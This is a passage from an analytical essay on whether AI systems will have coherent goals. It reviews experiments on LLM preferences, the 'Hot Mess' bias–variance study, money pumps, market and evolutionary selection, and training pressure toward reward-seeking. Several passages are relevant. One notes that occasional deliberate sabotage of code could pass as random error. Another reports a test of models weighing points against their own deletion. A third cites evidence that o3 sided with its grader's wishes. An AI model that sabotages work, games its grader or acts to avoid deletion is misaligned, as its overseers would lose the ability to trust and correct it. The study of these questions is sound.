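Another experiment tested whether models' preferences in one setting predicted their choices in another. Wang and colleagues let the models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would elicit similar writing. When given a choice between these and real questions from Quora, almost every model preferred the constructed ones. The models' free writing therefore predicted their later choices, but they may have preferred the constructed questions for other reasons, such as the quality of the writing, since they preferred well-written questions in general.

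More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Some models strongly favored either the first or the second option listed. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, the correlation without them was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for counting inconsistent choices, but less helpful for predicting what a model will do when it isn't choosing from a list of two.

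Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the consequences of an action. In their game, a model could take one, two or three points, and the prompt told it to score as many as possible. In one version, taking three points would bring a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another, taking two points earned the model free time. They tested eight models on six such consequences, 50 times at each level.

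Mikaelson and colleagues looked for models that gave up the third point gradually as the penalty rose, or switched at a clear threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, took the three points until the risk of deletion reached about 50%. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met their standard, while 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. The researchers conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

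I don't think the 26 cases support this. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty doesn't violate any axiom. It may give the penalty no weight, or less weight than following the prompt.

The standard for coherence is also hard for a noisy agent to meet, because the share of three-point choices must move in one direction across all 11 levels. Suppose a model's true rate falls evenly from 95% to 5%, or nine percentage points per level. With 50 trials at each level, chance alone would produce at least one rise in more than two out of three such experiments. GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions counted as weak because its rate of taking three points did not move in only one direction, although that rate varied by 90 percentage points.

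### From survey answers to games

Strategic games test preferences more severely, because several of the things an agent values can conflict in one decision. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 survey-like tests of how they weigh their own money against other people's money, inequality and the environment. The models also played three games with a partner that followed a rule stated in the prompt. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the tests and to each game. Apart from a constant factor, it is

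U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own money, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. For the games, they also estimated how often a model made random choices, repeated its last move or looked only one step ahead, so that careless play would not count as selfishness.

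In the tests, all three models weighted both players' money about equally, so a, the weight on the partner's money, was near ½. In the games, a was close to 0. Suppose that a token paid into a common fund returns 0.4 to the model and 0.8 to its partner, and ignore the environment and inequality. With a = ½, keeping the token is worth 0.5 and paying it in is worth 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the model should pay. With a = 0, keeping it is worth 1 and paying it in is worth 0.4. In the final rounds of all three games, the models earned more for themselves than the utilities from the tests predicted.

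The functions fitted to one game still helped predict choices in the others. The models' choices were therefore somewhat consistent across settings, which the survey-like tests did not detect. Part of this predictive success may come from habits, because Abels and colleagues carried over the estimated mistakes as well as the preferences from one game to the others.

The transfer also had limits. When the prompt told the models to care only about the environment, the estimated weight they placed on the environment averaged 0.88 in one game and 0.99 in another, but 0.42 in a game about sharing a resource that could run out.

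In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) study decisions under uncertainty. They ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would do, then find the utility function that best explains its decisions. Wang and colleagues report that this method revealed only moderate internal coherence.

### Consistent and random errors

A different approach looks at how models fail. If a model errs because it is pursuing the wrong goal, its errors should all point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

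error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

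For coding tasks, each automatic test was scored 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed, and error was measured as the squared distance from a perfect score. If the model passes a test with probability p, its average error on that test is 1 − p, made up of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, which is p. It is therefore 0.9 for a test the model passes nine times in ten and 0.1 for a test it passes once in ten.

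The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were substantially more random. A larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less random, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also made errors less random, because the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

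Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. A simple program walked downhill on the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks learned to write out the program's next step as a string of digits. Each network then had to walk by itself, starting every step from wherever its last one had ended. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue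 it steadily. They expect advanced AI to fail more like an industrial accident than like an agent with the wrong goal, unless its developers trained it on the wrong objective.

If anything, the imitation experiment seems to favor the coherence argument. One goal plus noise describes a large network that heads for b with some scatter well, and the description becomes more accurate as the network grows.

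### Random errors with a stable goal

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum writer RobertM objects that this technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but the error is so small that the model could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would still be a much better situation, because any goal the model wasn't trained to pursue would vary between runs and over time.

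The measurements do not establish that. A strong chess player who blunders in one game out of twenty, differently each time, has random errors and a constant goal. An error that the measure counts as random can also be deliberate. Suppose a model sabotages its code in one run out of a hundred, always failing the same test, and passes that test in every other run. By the formula for coding tasks, its error-incoherence on that test is 0.99. Sohl-Dickstein holds that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about a particular unwanted outcome, but this is true only if the model brings about that outcome in most runs of the same task.

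In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the authors agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the main result. RobertM had objected that AI companies are working hard to build systems that reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this work reduces the total error but puts no meaningful pressure on how the error divides into bias and variance.

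*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that answers may also vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, whichever model is answering. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the random part combines failures with different causes and remedies. All the language models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025, and there seems to be no replication on later ones.

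### Explaining the gap

High accuracy in predicting models' answers to held-out survey questions doesn't confirm the coherence argument, since the same models' writing didn't follow their apparent preferences. The gap between their survey answers and their writing doesn't show that they escape the argument either, because it has at least two other explanations.

The surveys may have measured utilities over the wrong outcomes. A model may put high utility on following instructions or playing its role well, and almost none on a prize mentioned in a prompt. This would explain why Zhou and Ackerman could improve the writing with an instruction or a role but not with a prize. To test this explanation, researchers would have to list such outcomes in advance, fit a utility function to some tasks and predict behavior in others. If they could add outcomes like "doing what the prompt asks" after each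 failed prediction, they could make the function fit any behavior.

Alternatively, the models may not be competent enough to act on their preferences. In that case, the gap should shrink in more capable models, or when a prompt explains how extra effort raises the chance of winning. The essays written with reasoning count somewhat against this explanation, but Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

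To escape the coherence arguments, a capable model would have to waste nothing even though its actions fit no single utility function over outcomes fixed in advance. None of these studies measured waste. A researcher could measure it by giving a model a fixed number of planning words to divide between two competition entries with different prizes. Suppose that each word adds the same amount to an entry's chance of winning, that the model has no settled preference between the prizes, and that the researcher then makes one prize slightly better. An indifferent model would put all its planning into that entry, while a model with a preferential gap might keep dividing its words as before.

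To check for waste, the researcher could announce two rounds in advance, with the same two prizes in each. Planning would help the first entry more in one round and the second entry more in the other. A model that in each round planned for the entry that planning helped less would have a lower chance of each prize than it could have had. If a model avoided this mistake and still failed to respond to small improvements, that would be much better evidence that it escapes coherence arguments than any of the gaps found so far.

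## Whether training, markets and evolution remove incoherence

A model that wastes something in such a test might stop doing so after more training, as the coherence argument's second premise predicts. If something does push agents toward coherence, the result might be an expected utility maximizer, or only an agent that avoids the losses it actually encounters.

### Grace's argument for a pressure

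Grace argues that the threat of needless loss gives an inconsistent agent some incentive to become more consistent, even if it doesn't prove what the agent will end up like. AI Impacts lists roughly what has to be true for this incentive to change the agent:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread over many preferences.
- The likely loss is large enough to deserve its attention.
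- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It can alter its own preferences.

The condition about motivation is not trivially met. Mr. S. ends up a dollar poorer, but he wanted every swap, so he could just as well conclude that losing a dollar this way is good. A developer whose agent loses money like this has a clear reason to change the agent. But that developer is already trying to make the agent share the developer's preferences, and wanting it to be coherent may add little to this motive.

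Grace expects reform to leave an agent mostly unchanged but less conflicted. In her example, a creature is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. With a single price, it would waste less and so pursue its existing aims more forcefully.

The same example shows how the pressure could remove a loss without producing an expected utility maximizer. The creature has a preferential gap, so it might buy a red ball for fourteen blue ones and later sell it for eleven. Trading at a fixed rate of twelve would prevent the loss. The creature could also prevent it by remembering that it gave fourteen and refusing to accept less, which is Thornley's rule applied to balls. The loss gives the creature a reason to adopt one of these repairs, but no reason to prefer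 the fixed rate. The choice would have to depend on something else, such as the resources that memory requires or the gains from the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell described. AI Impacts also allows that the pressure may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

### Bales on the cost of removing every flaw

Bales grants that people's efforts to make AI competent will probably make it less exploitable. He doubts that these efforts will remove every vulnerability, because complete protection may not be worth what it takes to achieve.

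Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, even though companies face fierce competition. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. One majority then prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. Bales infers that such circles do little harm in practice, or that majority voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. Common rules of order can also protect boards by preventing anyone from bringing back a defeated motion at the same meeting. The board then can't go round the circle, even though it still has no consistent ranking.

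Consistency also gives an agent only limited protection from exploitation. Someone who could exploit circular preferences could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and these can work on an agent that violates no axiom. Developers might therefore gain more by teaching a system about finance than by removing its last inconsistencies.

An AI system that designs its own successor has a further reason to hesitate before removing circular preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without circular preferences must lack at least one of these, and might prefer A to C instead. The successor would then pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers worse. The original would have to weigh this against the losses it expects from keeping its circular preferences.

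Bales ends with the weaker forecast that advanced AI may approximate an agent that nobody can exploit. The approximation would be closest in situations that the AI often meets and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Its remaining flaws would then be in situations where they rarely do it any harm.

### What inconsistent shoppers could lose

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measured the share of spending that a trader could extract from someone who made a cycle of contradictory purchases. A shopper who spent $20 on food she could have had for $16 would score 4/20, or 20%. They found many violations in records of households' food purchases, but the extractable amounts were mostly small. After allowing for errors in the data, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent.

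These figures measure how much money the households could have lost, since nobody was collecting it. The households may have learned to avoid expensive inconsistencies, or may never have had a reason to correct cheap ones. Widely deployed AI could be more vulnerable than the households, because copies of a model tend to share its flaws and a trader who finds a flaw could exploit it thousands of times.

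### When competition protects the inconsistent

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, showed that competition among traders can protect even people with very odd preferences from exploitation. Suppose Mr. S. would pay up to a dollar for the swap that returns him to job A. A department head with no rivals can charge him the dollar. If other people can arrange the same swap, one will offer it for 50 cents, another for 25, and so on until the fee barely covers the cost of the paperwork.

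Their theorem concerns a competitive economy in which nobody can influence prices. Consumers can have false beliefs about their own future behavior and almost any preferences, as long as the value of what they consume at one time doesn't depend on what they consume at another. In equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with.

Gustafsson remarks that competing exploiters still leave the victim poorer, but he is thinking of exploiters who divide up a fixed loss, whereas Laibson and Yariv's traders undercut each other. Such undercutting would protect an AI agent that can compare offers, but not one on a platform where a single company controls every offer, or one whose flaw only a single trader has discovered. Competition also can't restore resources that the trades use up, such as the fuel that Omohundro's driver burns.

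If rival exploiters compete away the profit from exploiting an agent, the agent loses little by staying inconsistent and so has little reason to change, which weakens the coherence argument.

### When mistaken traders run out of money

Markets might remove bad decision-makers by a slower route, as their wealth passes to better ones. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and, later, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) proved results of this kind for traders who disagree about probabilities. In the basic version, traders with less accurate beliefs end up with a vanishing share of consumption, under these conditions:

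- Traders can bet on every uncertain event.
- The total amount of goods in the economy stays between fixed limits, so it neither runs out nor grows forever.
- All the traders are equally patient.
- Every trader maximizes expected utility over time.

Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin, and each has a utility equal to the logarithm of its consumption. One correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the other gives it 0.7. Each toss multiplies the mistaken trader's consumption, relative to the other's, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result. Heads multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and tails by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so one of each multiplies it by 0.84. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the mistaken trader's relative consumption is about one six-thousandth of its starting value.

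A mistaken trader can survive if it is more patient than the accurate one. If the accurate trader values consumption in the next period at 0.9 times consumption now, the mistaken trader survives if its figure is above about 0.98, because it then saves enough to make up for its bad bets. When traders can't bet on everything, a mistaken trader may do better than an accurate one even if they are equally patient, for example if its mistake leads it to save more.

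These theorems compare good forecasters with bad ones among traders who all already satisfy the expected utility axioms. They give a reason to expect accurate and patient AI agents to accumulate wealth, but they don't show what happens to an agent with circular preferences or preferential gaps.

### Animals that choose in circles

Natural selection can favor circular choices, in which an animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, considered an animal that repeatedly chooses between food sources. Its best choice depends on its reserves and on what it can fall back on later. In a similar small example with invented numbers, an animal must find two meals in two days or starve, and it can visit one source a day.

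| Source | Two meals | One meal | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 20% |

Only two of the sources are nearby, and both will still be there tomorrow. If the animal finds two meals on the first day, it is safe. If it finds one, it should next visit the source with the better chance of at least one more meal. If it finds none, it should visit the source with the better chance of two meals. When A and C are nearby, starting with C gives a survival probability of 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.76.

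| Nearby sources | Best first visit | Survival | Survival after starting with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| B and C | B | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| A and C | C | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The animal most likely to survive chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Starting with C is a better plan when the fallback is A than when it is B, because after a day with no food, A offers a 50% chance of two meals and B only 35%.

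An experimenter could exploit this animal by convincing it each time that the two food sources on offer would stay, then taking a crumb from it for each switch. Nobody does this in the wild, so there is no selection pressure against its circular choices. But the animal doesn't escape the coherence argument. If the outcomes are survival and starvation, it maximizes expected utility, and its choices look circular only when we treat the food sources themselves as outcomes. Researchers who test language models on isolated pairs of options could likewise mistake coherent preferences for circular ones if a model treats each pair as information about its situation.

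### Copies that share the same luck

Selection can also favor a population whose members each seem to choose badly. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) imagine many copies of an AI agent, each of which must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards every copy that completes the task, and in the other 20% it rewards every copy that follows the rule. Rewarded copies reproduce, and the rest disappear.

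A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A line in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct has the highest long-run growth, although each copy succeeds only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

If each successful copy leaves three descendants, the mixed line multiplies by 2.4 in a task generation and by 0.6 in a conduct generation. Its long-run growth factor per generation is 2.4^0.8 × 0.6^0.2, or about 1.82. The line that always chooses the task has a higher expected growth factor over one generation, 2.4 compared with 2.04 for the mixed line, but it is certain to die out eventually.

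A copy that insists on the 80–20 mixture violates independence if it is judged by its own chance of reproducing, because independence implies that a mixture of two options can't be better than both. The line as a whole maximizes the expected logarithm of its size, which is a valid utility function. Selection again produces an expected utility maximizer, but the maximizer is the line, so an observer who studied one copy at a time would miss it.

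The result depends on the copies sharing the same luck. If the environment rewarded each copy independently, always choosing the task would win. Copies of an AI model do share some risks, since a developer who withdraws the model stops all of them at once. But developers don't usually keep models in proportion to how many copies succeeded. Brennan and colleagues also note that their experiments with small neural networks don't establish that deployed language models work this way.

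### What training can and cannot see

Reinforcement learning resembles selection because behavior that earns more reward becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, tracks how traits spread in language models during such training. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative reward.

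To apply this to coherence, suppose training copies a model's attempts at a task in proportion to their reward. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 attempts include a pointless circle of trades, and that the other 80 earn 10 points each.

| Situation | Reward for attempts with a circle | Share with a circle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The circle costs nothing | 10 | 20.0% |
| The circle costs one point | 9 | 18.4% |
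| The circle costs one point, but the same attempts explore more and gain two | 11 | 21.6% |

In the last row, incoherence spreads even though it is a disadvantage, because it comes with something useful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulates this kind of effect. With the reward function held fixed, traits became more common when they accompanied better actions and rarer when they accompanied worse ones, although the reward function did not include the traits.

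Yudkowsky replied to Shah that training removes strategies that go in circles. This holds only where going in circles lowers reward on the training tasks and no accompanying benefit offsets the loss. An inconsistency that appears only in situations absent from training does not affect reward, so training does not select against it.

### Coherence as a by-product of accuracy

Training does penalize incoherence in forecasting. The earlier agent gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain a probability of 60%. If its penalty on each question is the square of its error, its total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasting 50% for both would reduce the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again whether or not it rains. The incoherent forecasts are therefore a dominated strategy even without a bookmaker, and a developer who rewards accuracy will discourage them.

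Andrews reports a result that fits this reasoning. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The training didn't target consistency, but it reduced arbitrage violations, which are inconsistencies among related forecasts that an adversary could turn into a guaranteed gain. This supports the claim that pressure for competence can remove incoherence as a side effect. The result concerns beliefs, however, which can be checked against events, such as whether it rained. No later event shows that the woman choosing between Lisbon and Oslo should have had a firm preference.

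Learning to imitate text can introduce incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Suppose half the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write 70% of the formal texts, and those who deny it write 70% of the informal ones. A model that imitates the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% in a formal conversation and 30% in an informal one. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in the formal conversation, buy the same ticket back for 30 cents in the informal one, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

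More data or a larger network won't help, since the imitation is already perfect. The model's inferences about its texts are reasonable, because style is evidence of which author wrote them. But the person asking a question chooses its style, and that choice isn't evidence about whether the claim is true.

### Training against an exploiter

Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes giving a model artificial bets and budgets and penalizing it according to how far its answers violate the axioms. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another. A second model could search for problems that the first is likely to fail.

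As a training penalty, the efficiency index that compares shoppers' budgets can miss a violation when a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, though such ties almost never occur when prices are drawn at random. The money-pump index used by Echenique, Lee and Shum detects every violation of GARP, but it can jump when purchases change slightly, which makes it awkward to train on.

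A developer who trained a model this way would be deliberately making the coherence argument's forecast come true. A penalty based on expected utility would discourage the ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's example even where it causes no loss. A penalty based on GARP would push a model with preferential gaps to settle on one ranking. Andrews thinks some departures from expected utility may be desirable and suggests weaker axioms that permit them.

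Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer factual questions. Some versions were also penalized for inaccurate probabilities, and some received a further penalty for inconsistency, equal to a share of the best profit a simulated trader could guarantee by betting against them. The table gives that profit in cents per dollar staked, for claims and facts that the models had not trained on. The two formats are a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

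| Training | A claim and its negation (median) | The same claim in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Factual questions | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Factual questions and accuracy penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Factual questions, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.15 | 4.1 |

Training on facts alone made the model better at its task but not more coherent. The accuracy penalty reduced contradictions between a claim and its negation, but didn't make answers agree across formats. Only the trader made them agree. With the trader, the model's accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the version trained on factual questions alone.

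When Dragonevskiy used the trader without the accuracy penalty, two of the four runs collapsed. A model can avoid exploitation by the trader and still be useless, either by giving every claim a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with each other but have nothing to do with the truth. With the accuracy penalty, eight of ten runs avoided collapse. In a model with 7 billion parameters, contradictions over negation vanished, but one run in four answered factual questions barely better than chance.

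In another version, the trader was a small network that had to learn which bets were profitable. It came to place about 75% of its stakes on real opportunities and the rest on decoys, and the model it trained became about as coherent as one trained against a perfect trader. So a developer wouldn't need to list every possible inconsistency in advance. However, these traders bet against probabilities, and one that offered swaps might teach a model to remember what it had refused instead of to rank everything.

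Developers now mostly use gentler methods. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) lists several that push toward consistency, including training models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue, and giving them a stable character. It also cites evidence that models' personas still drift over long conversations.

### What varied training favors

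Advanced agents train on many kinds of tasks, and this variety may favor a single strategy over separate habits for each kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

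Suppose a model gets 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they all come from one environment, every attempt can reinforce a habit suited to that environment. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced by only ten attempts, while a general strategy such as reward-seeking can still be reinforced by all 1,000, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model of this competition in which reward-seeking wins if the environments are varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start.

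This is probably the best reason to expect training to produce something like an agent with one goal, and it doesn't involve exploitation. There is still little evidence from real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

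Even a thorough reward seeker might not have complete preferences over ordinary outcomes. Thornley and his coauthors rewarded short and long runs in a way that favored neither, and their agents kept choosing between them at random. If a grader never compares two kinds of result, seeking its approval gives an agent no reason to rank them. Varied training would then teach the agent one strategy for many environments but leave gaps in its preferences wherever the rewards didn't compare outcomes.
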